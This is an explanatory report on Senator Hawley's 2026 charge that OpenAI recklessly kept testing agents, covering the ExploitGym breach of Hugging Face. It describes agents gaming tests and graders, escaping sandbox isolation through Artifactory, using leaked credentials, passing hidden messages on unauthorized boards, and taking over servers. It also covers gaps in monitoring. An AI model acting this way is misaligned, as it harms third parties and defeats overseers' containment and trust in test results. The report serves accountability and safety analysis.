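# Senator Hawley's charge that OpenAI recklessly kept testing AI agents after detecting rogue behavior

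## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had not told the agents to attack anyone. They were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment designed to keep them off the internet, and they escaped. On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI and called the company "reckless" for continuing to test agents after it had detected them misbehaving.

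### Agents, training and tests

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps, rather than just answering a question as a chatbot does. It can run a program, read the error message, change the program and try again, for days if its budget allows.

The Hugging Face break-in happened during evaluations, which measure what a model can do without changing it. Some of the habits behind the break-in seem to come from training, where rewarding a model for completing a task makes whatever it did along the way more likely in future. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents probed their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code increasingly often over one of the training runs that produced the main model involved.

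For many of these tasks OpenAI puts the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can execute code without touching other systems. The isolation matters more than usual in a hacking test, because OpenAI runs such tests with its normal protections off. Customers' requests normally pass through classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Leaving them on would mostly test the classifiers, so a developer has to turn them off to find out what its model could do for someone who got past them. The test's creators tried it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. The default classifiers stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of attempts, and in the rest it made no progress toward an attack. With the classifiers off, the same model solved 120 tasks.

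That reasoning does not apply to every missing safeguard. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions to flag misconduct, on many of its training runs. Such a monitor can run during a test without reducing the model's performance. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not run its monitors on these evaluations.

### ExploitGym and its unsolved tasks

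The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. The paper introducing it, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026), describes 898 tasks made from real security flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of the team are academics, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

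Each task gives the agent a program, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a flag, a secret string that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. In the published version, a second AI agent also reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the first agent used a different flaw.

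The tasks are hard, and some may have no solution. Not every flaw that crashes a program can be used to take it over, and Wang and colleagues say they do not have a working attack for every task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the best score in May, solving 157 tasks under a two-hour limit.

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its test results for its August 26 technical report and found that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorized channel they used to plan their cheating, so the agents that looked for a way out were overwhelmingly stuck on their tasks.

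METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a second estimate, that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, and attributes it to the test's authors. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and it sent investigators into OpenAI after the breach. Its figure is higher than OpenAI's 22%, probably because METR counts a task as impossible if its specified flaw is useless for an attack. OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so such a task would count as solved if an agent found another way in.

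### The two models and the message board

An unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1), drove most of the attack. According to OpenAI, IM1 was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells to the public, and only a small number of staff used it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, which helps a model finish long jobs but can cause problems when a task is impossible. METR estimates that IM1 powered about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

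The agents got out through Artifactory, a software-package service made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted inside its research network. The sandboxes used for ExploitGym had no direct internet connection, but agents often need to install software, so Artifactory fetched packages from the internet for them and kept copies. Every such sandbox could therefore reach a shared service that had access to the internet.

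Agents misused both connections. Since May, agents in training runs had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI never authorized. OpenAI trained IM1 while the board was in use. On July 5 and 6, after heavy agent activity took Artifactory down, the company rebuilt it, which erased the board. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7.

### What the agents were after

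Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's example is an old boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. In ExploitGym, agents were meant to attack the target program through the specified flaw. Looking for help elsewhere was an unintended route, and Hugging Face was a sensible place to look because researchers store test data there.

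In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The material they took from Hugging Face's customers fits that description. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical report as finding that the only customer assets accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and to CyberGym, a closely related test, stored in five datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

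METR's investigators, who had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, give a more exact account. Within hours of setting up a new message board, agents had worked out how to compute the flags themselves. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag. According to METR, they mainly wanted information from Hugging Face about that grader, so that they could fool it.

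OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the computed flags for full marks, and OpenAI concludes that the effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

Whether the agents were looking for solutions or for clues about the grader, they were trying to pass a test, and no published evidence suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. But METR found that agents recognized the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, although OpenAI also quotes a few that refused. The task instructions had told agents to use only the specified flaw. One agent wrote of the Hugging Face attack, "This is arguably unauthorized", and a few words later, "Yet goal solution." This reasoning was published a month after Fortune suggested, in late July, that the models may not even have considered their work cheating, and it contradicts that suggestion.

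### The breach, July 8 to 13

Minutes after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. The first outside page they opened was a public bug tracker. Later that day they set up a new message board, which hundreds of agents eventually used. On July 9 they took control of a CyberGym application that a customer of the cloud-computing company Modal had left open to the internet. This gave them a base outside OpenAI's network.

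On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face access credentials that their owners had exposed in a public dataset. It confirmed that the credentials gave both read and write access to the site and posted them on the board for others to use.

The next day, July 11, agents turned from stray credentials to Hugging Face's own machines. Before 05:00, they had obtained internal settings and passwords from one of the company's servers. An agent ran the first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. Agents reached more servers that evening, and before midnight an agent had full control of one production machine. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code in a single place to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

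At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. The remaining agents carried on. On July 12 they collected passwords for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging system, and downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file. Early on July 13 they copied source code. One agent proposed a change to a private Hugging Face code repository, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face shut the agents out the same day.

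According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained limited internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models and datasets, and says that the company checked its published software and found it clean. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the affected passwords, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The agents had much more access than they used. They had shown that they could create new workloads on Hugging Face's computing clusters, and they held keys to many of the company's internal systems.

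### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It had reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events and determined that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack from start to finish, but it wrote, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents." The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had accessed any of OpenAI's data.

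On July 19, a security monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs that evening. They did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

The connection between the two companies' incidents emerged almost by accident on July 20. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them while cleaning up after an intrusion into its own systems. According to programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realized that the two incidents were one when it learned of the earlier cancellation. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in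 their own evidence.

OpenAI announced its models' involvement on July 21 and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is true only in a loose sense. The July 19 alert came six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, and a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own network triggered it. OpenAI's technical report states that this separate attack played no part in the events that led to Hugging Face.

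## What exactly did Hawley accuse OpenAI of?

Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened a Senate investigation into the breach two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report. His letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is dated September 9, 2026. He called the company reckless, complained that it had withheld details, and gave it until October 1 to answer.

### The letter and its demands

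Senator Josh Hawley wrote as chairman of the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, part of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. AI is not the subcommittee's usual subject. In September 2025, Hawley's office publicized a subcommittee hearing on "America's Fire Truck Crisis" and announced that he had asked about delays in tornado relief for Missouri.

In his letter, Hawley asked what might happen if AI agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), a report for the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. He then asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

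In the letter, Hawley asks OpenAI 16 questions and demands records. According to Kapko, he wants internal communications, detailed technical information and the reasoning behind decisions that OpenAI's leaders made around the hack. The technical records could show when OpenAI's systems first detected the misbehavior, and the internal messages could show who heard about it. The leaders' reasoning is the only direct evidence of why testing continued.

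OpenAI does not have to hand any of this over. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that a letter with a deadline is not a subpoena, and that companies often answer such letters with documents that reveal little. The article suggests three questions OpenAI should be able to answer: why the evaluations restarted in July, who authorized the restart, and whether anyone reported an early sighting of the misbehavior to their superiors.

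Hawley also objected that OpenAI "redacted many important details" in its published report and that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into the events before and after the attack. Axios likewise calls the outside investigation, by METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, incomplete and limited in scope. Most of the public evidence for Hawley's accusation of recklessness comes from the report he considers incomplete, so the missing details could strengthen or weaken his case.

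### Why Hawley wrote that week

Senator Josh Hawley told Altman that he was acting "in light of new, disturbing evidence". News outlets differ on what prompted him. Axios, which obtained the letter first, traces the investigation to the findings in OpenAI's own report. Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* traces it to AI researchers' warnings that week about human extinction. The letter covers both subjects, and Hawley's office announced an investigation into OpenAI for "Hacking, Existential Risk of AI Products". Axios's explanation makes more sense for the part of the letter about how OpenAI ran its tests in July, because the researchers' warnings did not address that.

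The warnings began on Tuesday, September 8, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, said both cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story. He accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

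Hawley's letter attributes that estimate to "three Anthropic researchers". Kapko names only Coxon and Hubinger, and links the figure only to Hubinger. The warnings help explain the letter's urgency but only weakly support its accusation, because Coxon and Hubinger were talking about where AI is heading, and none of the coverage of the letter indicates that either had inside knowledge of the ExploitGym tests.

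Reuters also reported that week that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission. In a letter to Altman on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, described a "more sprawling and significant campaign" to evade safeguards than OpenAI had disclosed (Blumenthal, 2026). He set a deadline of September 24, earlier than Hawley's. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* lists previous containment failures and restrictions on the outside investigators among the subjects he raised. Blumenthal was mainly asking what else the agents had done, while Hawley's accusation concerns what OpenAI did once it knew about some of their misbehavior.

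Hawley's letter made the pressure on OpenAI bipartisan. Before it, The Next Web notes, the pressure had come from Democrats in Congress and from state officials. House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas had sent the company 23 questions, and 42 attorneys general had opened an investigation. On the date of Hawley's letter, OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules requiring developers to give written notice whenever a model got around security controls.

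### Three versions of the charge

Reuters, Axios and CyberScoop all quote Hawley's word "reckless", but none quotes the full sentence. Their paraphrases describe three different charges.

According to a Reuters story, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, Hawley accused OpenAI of being reckless "in continuing testing despite detecting rogue AI behavior". This version of the charge is the easiest to check, because checking it takes a date on which OpenAI detected the behavior and evidence of testing after that date.

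According to Axios, Hawley objected that OpenAI did not take "more drastic action" after its researchers learned that the agents had gone rogue. "More drastic" implies that OpenAI did something, so the dispute is about whether it did enough. Under this version of the charge, OpenAI could have a good defense for continuing to test if, for instance, it had first closed the agents' route to the internet. Stopping a single run, however, could still have been too little.

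Kapko reports that Hawley criticized OpenAI's leadership for "reckless" activities leading up to the breach. This charge is much broader, because it could cover choices OpenAI made before anyone had noticed anything wrong, such as connecting the sandboxes to Artifactory or leaving its monitors off during the evaluations.

Axios also paraphrases Hawley as saying that researchers knew about the behavior, while CyberScoop has him blaming leaders. If both are right, it matters a great deal what, if anything, the researchers told the leaders. The Next Web, relying on Reuters for the letter, writes of a "decision" to keep testing, which implies that somebody considered the misbehavior and chose to carry on, though tests can also continue because nobody thinks to stop them.

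The Reuters version is the best one to examine because it is specific and covers the period when OpenAI might still have prevented the attack.

### Five claims that evidence can test

At full strength, the charge that OpenAI recklessly kept testing contains five claims:

1. OpenAI detected the rogue behavior before the breach.
2. It understood what it had detected.
3. It kept testing.
4. Stopping would have prevented the breach.
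5. Continuing was reckless, and not merely mistaken.

A company can "detect" rogue behavior in several senses. A server can log an agent's message that no employee reads. An engineer can read the message and tell nobody. A manager with the power to stop the tests can hear about the problem, but only as a complaint about an overloaded server. It therefore matters who at OpenAI knew, as well as when.

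According to The Next Web's summary of OpenAI's own account, in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission. The outlet concludes that Hawley's charge "is not speculative", which is fair regarding detection and continued testing. But in the same account OpenAI says it did not understand the implications at the time, and if that is true, the case for recklessness is considerably weaker.

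For the charge to hold, someone with authority over the tests must have realized that agents with hacking skills, running without the usual protections, had a way out of their sandboxes. It would be unreasonable to require that this person also foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular. But knowing only that agents were leaving odd files in a package service would not be enough, since an engineer could reasonably take that for a nuisance.

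It is also unclear what "testing" covers. OpenAI could have halted one run, the whole ExploitGym evaluation, all use of IM1, or the training of its models. These are separate decisions, possibly made by separate teams, so a team that noticed the message board during training would not necessarily have been in charge of the tests that led to the attack. In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations after rebuilding Artifactory, so "continuing" is not quite the right word for what it did then. A restart is harder to excuse than a failure to interrupt, because someone has to start the runs again.

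Stopping the tests until engineers had found and closed the agents' route to the internet would have prevented the agents from using that route to reach Hugging Face. A pause of a few days might only have delayed the attack if OpenAI had then resumed testing with the same connection to Artifactory.

Whether halting the tests would have helped is a separate question from whether OpenAI was reckless. OpenAI could have been reckless to continue even if a halt would have come too late, just as a driver who speeds past a school is reckless even if he hits no one. It is also possible that a halt would have prevented everything, but that the people who carried on made an honest mistake.

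Hawley's charge of recklessness depends largely on what OpenAI understood, because in law recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. In a letter published by Representative Casar's office, House Democrats had asked about "potential negligence", a milder term that ordinarily means a failure to take reasonable care, whether or not anyone recognized the danger. In a follow-up letter, Casar criticized "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", faults that OpenAI could have committed without knowing that its agents were misbehaving. If the evidence shows that OpenAI saw the behavior and kept testing but did not grasp the danger, "negligence" may be more accurate than "recklessness".

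### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not comment in time for the first reports by Axios and Reuters. On September 10, spokesperson Nate Evans sent a short statement responding to Hawley and to Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who had separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks. In the statement, which ABC News and Kapko both quote from, Evans called the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and a warning about increasingly capable AI "across the industry". He said OpenAI had carried out an "extensive investigation" and published a "detailed report" on what happened and how it is improving its security.

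Evans did not dispute the word "reckless" or defend the choice to keep testing. The statement does not directly address any of the five claims, and it shifts attention from what OpenAI did in May, June and July to a risk for the whole industry. It does refer to the technical report, which partly answers Hawley. In that report, OpenAI acknowledges that a team saw the behavior and that evaluations later resumed, but denies having understood the implications. The statement does not answer, even indirectly, whether a halt would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face or whether OpenAI had a good reason to continue. The company later gave Congress fuller replies.

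## Which warning signs appeared before the breach, and who noticed them?

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the agents' misuse of Artifactory back to April 20, almost twelve weeks before one of them ran a command on a Hugging Face server. By June 26, agents had built a message board, reached the internet and taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI acknowledges only one occasion in that period when its staff saw any of this.

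### From a stray file to administrator access

On April 20, an agent wrote a file to Artifactory. OpenAI does not say what the agent was working on or what the file was for.

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to get Artifactory to fetch outside material for it. The attempt failed but left another file behind.

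On May 12, an agent in a different training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In written reasoning that OpenAI published in its blog post, the agent doubted that it could communicate this way ("but likely no"). By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. The shared credentials OpenAI had given them for downloading software also let them write files, so they did not have to hack anything.

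On May 26, agents reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. The May 8 agent had tried this and failed. That evening, agents on what OpenAI calls an unrelated research workload got around their internet restrictions through WebCache, a service that gave some agents controlled access to web content. They had found publicly exposed access tokens belonging to six Hugging Face users. Within an hour they had written a file to Hugging Face, requested a new private dataset there, and set up a small relay application, which they used to run a Google search. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the July breach, although agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials in both.

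OpenAI rarely says which records it used for an entry in its chronology, so the last column of this table gives the kind of evidence that the company's descriptions suggest.

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | Did anyone notice at the time? | Evidence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote a stray file to Artifactory | OpenAI reports no sighting | Artifactory's record of the file |
| May 8 | Tried to get online through Artifactory and failed | OpenAI reports no sighting | Record of the agent's reasoning and actions |
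| May 12 | Left the first note to other agents | OpenAI reports no sighting | The note and the agent's reasoning |
| May 13 | Used an exposed token to look for the missing file on Hugging Face; other agents began answering notes | No | OpenAI's reconstruction and later outside research |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory; others wrote to Hugging Face through WebCache | In part: around this date, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access | Network records and OpenAI's brief account of the sighting |
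| June 4 | Used Artifactory to contact a public web relay | OpenAI reports no sighting | Record of the request |
| June 12 | Got a reply from one of Artifactory's internal interfaces | OpenAI reports no sighting | Record of the request and reply |
| June 17 | Held the first confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of Artifactory | OpenAI reports no sighting | The messages |
| June 26 | Shared instructions for misusing Artifactory, then gained administrator access and created two administrator accounts | OpenAI reports no sighting that day; responders found the compromise on July 5 | The accounts, added software and agents' reasoning |

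The chronology is probably incomplete. OpenAI lists a file written to Hugging Face on May 26 as the earliest it can confirm on any outside platform. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller has since found evidence of agents using two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for ways in, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded or that the probing was part of the July attack.

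OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. In that disclosure, OpenAI wrote that an agent had used an exposed token to look for a file, but did not mention any probing of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI may therefore have had records of part of the episode without recognizing the rest, even after a long investigation.

No one outside the company has checked the April and May entries as a whole. METR's investigation covered a period that OpenAI set, starting on June 26, and its scope excluded the earlier training incidents.

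### What an internal team saw in late May

According to one sentence in OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw "an agent engage in message board activity" and more than one case of disallowed internet access around the time agents first reached the internet through Artifactory. The blog post repeats this and dates it to "as early as late May".

This shows that people at OpenAI saw rogue behavior more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI does not identify the team. It could have been a security team, a safety team or the researchers running the training, and each would have had different responsibilities and different power to stop a run. It is also unclear whether the team was reading the agent's transcript, investigating a fault or responding to an automated warning.

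Going by OpenAI's wording, the team may have understood rather little. It saw "an agent", singular, using what OpenAI now calls a message board, a term the company may have applied only later. Seeing one odd note in a package service would not necessarily have shown the team that many agents were exchanging notes. The internet access is harder to discount, because it was disallowed and the team saw more than one instance. But OpenAI does not say whether those agents went through Artifactory or WebCache, or whether the team connected the internet access with the notes. It also does not say whether the agent using the message board was running on IM1, the model that later drove most of the attack, or on one of the other research models OpenAI was training that spring.

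OpenAI also does not say what the team concluded or whom it told. On June 4, agents were still sending requests to the outside world through Artifactory, so any action the team took had not permanently closed that route. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling the July 5 security incident did not know that the message board existed. Either the team's observation never reached them, or the version they received did not make clear what the agents were doing.

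In the blog post, OpenAI admits that "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the breach. This suggests that teams failed to pass information to each other, though the admission may refer partly to the June 27 security alert. The admission leaves unclear whether the team raised an alarm that others ignored or saw no need to raise one.

The two documents, which OpenAI published on the same day, also describe the early signals differently. According to the technical report, with hindsight some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". According to the blog post, they "should have". Only the blog post's wording amounts to an admission that the company fell short. Neither document specifies which signals or what response.

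Some press accounts attribute more knowledge to OpenAI than it has admitted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly reports that the team observed an agent using the board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, stating that the company "knew in late May" that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. The team saw the internet access, but OpenAI has not said that anyone had identified the flaw by then.

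OpenAI staff may have seen a second warning sign in June. According to The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*, outside researchers recorded visits linked to OpenAI on June 21 to a German wiki where agents were posting. The posts largely stopped the next day, and the researchers infer that OpenAI stepped in. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. If the researchers are right, then shortly before the ExploitGym agents took over Artifactory, someone at OpenAI knew that agents were communicating without permission.

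### Signs that sat in the records

Apart from the late-May sighting, the signs in the table were detectable, but there is no evidence that anyone detected them at the time. Some, such as the April 20 file, would have meant little to a person who came across them. That file was one unexplained item in a busy package service, and it looks significant now mainly because of what followed. But anyone who opened the May 12 note would have seen one agent asking others for help. The May 26 activity was more serious, because agents were using other people's credentials to write to Hugging Face's site, and their requests passed through a service that OpenAI ran.

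Whether OpenAI should have caught these signs depends partly on what it was monitoring, and its two accounts of that are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's blog post says that before the breach its chain-of-thought monitors covered "many of our frontier RL training runs" (RL, or reinforcement learning, is training by reward). Its technical report says that monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents "rather than research workloads". Both can be true if the monitored runs were mostly for models intended for release, but OpenAI does not say whether monitors covered the runs of May 8 and May 12. If they did, they either missed the behavior or flagged it without effect; otherwise, nobody may have been watching those runs.

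### What OpenAI found when it went back

After the breach, OpenAI used its newest monitoring techniques to search the records of past training and evaluation runs. The review covered the agents' written reasoning, actions and final answers in millions of attempts at tasks.

OpenAI published charts for a training run that contributed to IM1. They show that agents increasingly probed their surroundings over part of the run, while the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply, but that chart has an expanded vertical scale, so the steep line represents a small share of attempts. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes agents' use of improvised channels in training as rare.

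The review also found a case in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the testing interface, used it to copy the original, and submitted the copy. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full control of the machine, and used that control to change the time.

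Both agents earned a reward. Such rewards plausibly explain the rising lines, and they mean training was strengthening the habits that agents later displayed at Hugging Face. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to IM1's behavior in its hacking tests.

Hindsight made the review much easier. OpenAI says it improved its monitors' recall for the kinds of behavior that occurred in the breach. Recall is the share of real cases that a monitor catches, and it rises when investigators know what to look for. In OpenAI's illustration, an agent hides a message to other agents in a web address, giving its answer to one question and asking for the answer to another. A monitor with no reason to expect such messages could easily take this for a request to a page that does not exist, but after the breach OpenAI knew that agents hid messages in places like this.

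A more sensitive monitor usually also raises more false alarms. Investigators have time to sort through those afterwards, but a monitor that interrupts live research has to be more selective.

The upward trends are probably not a product of hindsight. If OpenAI used the same monitor throughout the run, extra sensitivity would tend to raise the early counts as well as the late ones. But staff in May or June could not necessarily have seen a trend that investigators found in August. OpenAI gives no calendar dates for the run, so outsiders cannot tell how much the behavior had increased by the late-May sighting.

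OpenAI also has a reasonable explanation for why staff might have seen such behavior and not been alarmed. Cheating is common in training, and most of what OpenAI found was mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites. Developers even want agents to find shortcuts in some tasks, which makes it hard to define cheating. A researcher who had seen hundreds of agents cheat might well have treated another case as routine. This explanation is more convincing for the notes than for the internet access, because if an agent gets online from an environment meant to keep it offline, the barrier does not work, whatever the agent's purpose.

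### Training is not testing

The May warning signs whose origin OpenAI describes came from training runs and other research work, in which agents were filling in spreadsheets and looking for protein data. None had been told to hack anything. In *What Happened*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the agents built their first message board "without the excuse" of taking a hacking test. The first sign that OpenAI says occurred during an ExploitGym evaluation is the takeover of Artifactory on June 26.

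News reports don't always distinguish training from testing. The Next Web describes the models that escaped in late May as "in testing", and CyberScoop places the agent that wrote the May 12 note "in a testing environment", although OpenAI says it was in a training run. Hawley's charge, as Reuters paraphrases it, has the same ambiguity. If "testing" means any work with experimental agents, OpenAI did continue testing after it had seen rogue behavior. But if it means the ExploitGym evaluation, the late-May team saw misbehavior in a different activity and may not have known that the hacking tests also relied on Artifactory.

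The narrower meaning makes the late-May sighting weaker evidence for the charge as worded. Watching an agent cheat on an office task gives a team less reason to fear a break-in than watching one that was trained to persist, given hacking tasks and run without the usual protections.

OpenAI continued to train research models while the message board and the route to the internet remained open, which risked rewarding agents for using them. It then gave one of those models a hacking test in sandboxes connected to the same service. A charge that OpenAI recklessly kept training its agents would fit the events of late May better than Hawley's charge about testing. His charge fits more closely from June 27, when a security alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run that was still under way.

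## Why did testing continue after the June 27 alert and restart on July 7?

OpenAI had two clear chances to stop its hacking tests before the breach. On June 27, security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. On July 5, they discovered an administrator-level takeover of Artifactory, and by July 7 the company was running hacking evaluations again. OpenAI's August reports give no reason for the June decision. The reasons they give for the July restart are that engineers had repaired Artifactory and that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board.

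### The alert on June 27

On June 26, the day before the alert, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access to it. At least one agent that used this access was running on IM1. On June 27, a security tool detected a port sweep inside OpenAI's research network, in which a program tried one machine after another to see which services would respond. Intruders often use port sweeps to find their next target.

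According to OpenAI's technical report, responders linked the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as "an improvised message board and a network pivot". A pivot is a machine that an intruder uses to reach others it cannot reach directly. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

OpenAI says the staff "advised" this, while Axios says they "determined" it. "Advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, perhaps the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI does not identify either group or say whether anyone considered a smaller step, such as cutting the run off from Artifactory or turning on the monitors that read agents' reasoning.

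The staff may have been relieved to learn that the scanning inside their network came from a company test in which agents were supposed to hack things, not from an outside attacker. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the responders also did not know that agents by then controlled Artifactory. They found the unauthorized administrator account only on July 5.

But tracing the scan to ExploitGym should have worried OpenAI's staff more. Each ExploitGym task gives an agent one program and one flaw to attack, and doesn't involve scanning OpenAI's research network. If agents were using Artifactory as a pivot, they were already reaching beyond their sandboxes. The staff could have seen that the isolation had failed without predicting an attack on another company.

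The decision also concerned only one run. OpenAI would probably have lost some test results and a little time by stopping it, far less than by halting all hacking evaluations or the training of a model. On June 29, two days after the alert, agents ran their own code on Artifactory through a plug-in they had installed, which gave them lasting control of the service. Until July 4, they used the message board to share commands, results and credentials. OpenAI does not say whether these agents belonged to the run the staff had looked at.

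### The outage and the repair

Late on July 4, heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI's technical report contains two slightly different accounts of how the company then discovered the takeover. According to the main text, a monitoring alert on July 5 prompted the investigation. According to the 19:50 UTC entry in the chronology at the end, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring the service and then opened a security incident. In both accounts, OpenAI discovered the takeover almost nine days after it happened, and only after the service had failed.

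The responders found an account that should not have existed, unauthorized storage areas, plug-ins that could run commands, and altered settings. Michael Dalton, who works on security at OpenAI, said at the Black Hat security conference in August that "the agents had taken over the internal Artifactory", according to SC Media (2026). Dalton spoke after a month's investigation, but the responders had revoked the agents' credentials and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send, which suggests that they suspected agents at the time.

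They also worked fast. They took Artifactory offline on July 5, preserved its storage, and had a rebuilt version online by 01:16 UTC on July 6. That was less than five and a half hours after the time OpenAI gives for the security incident. Over those two days they removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker.

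Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory failed, so anyone checking would have had some reason to believe the repair had worked. OpenAI does not say who made the attempts. If agents did, they were already looking for a way out before the hacking evaluations resumed, and they must have been doing some other kind of research at the time.

### The restart

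OpenAI's technical report says cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Some reports date the restart to July 8, possibly because the timeline in OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuilding of Artifactory under that date. The technical report's more precise chronology puts the rebuild on July 6. Time zones add to the confusion, because agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, which was 5:06 p.m. on July 7 in California. The repaired barrier therefore lasted about a day at most after the hacking tests resumed.

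Neither document names the person who approved the restart or describes any test that Artifactory had to pass first. The blog post says only that evaluations resumed with "these mitigations in place".

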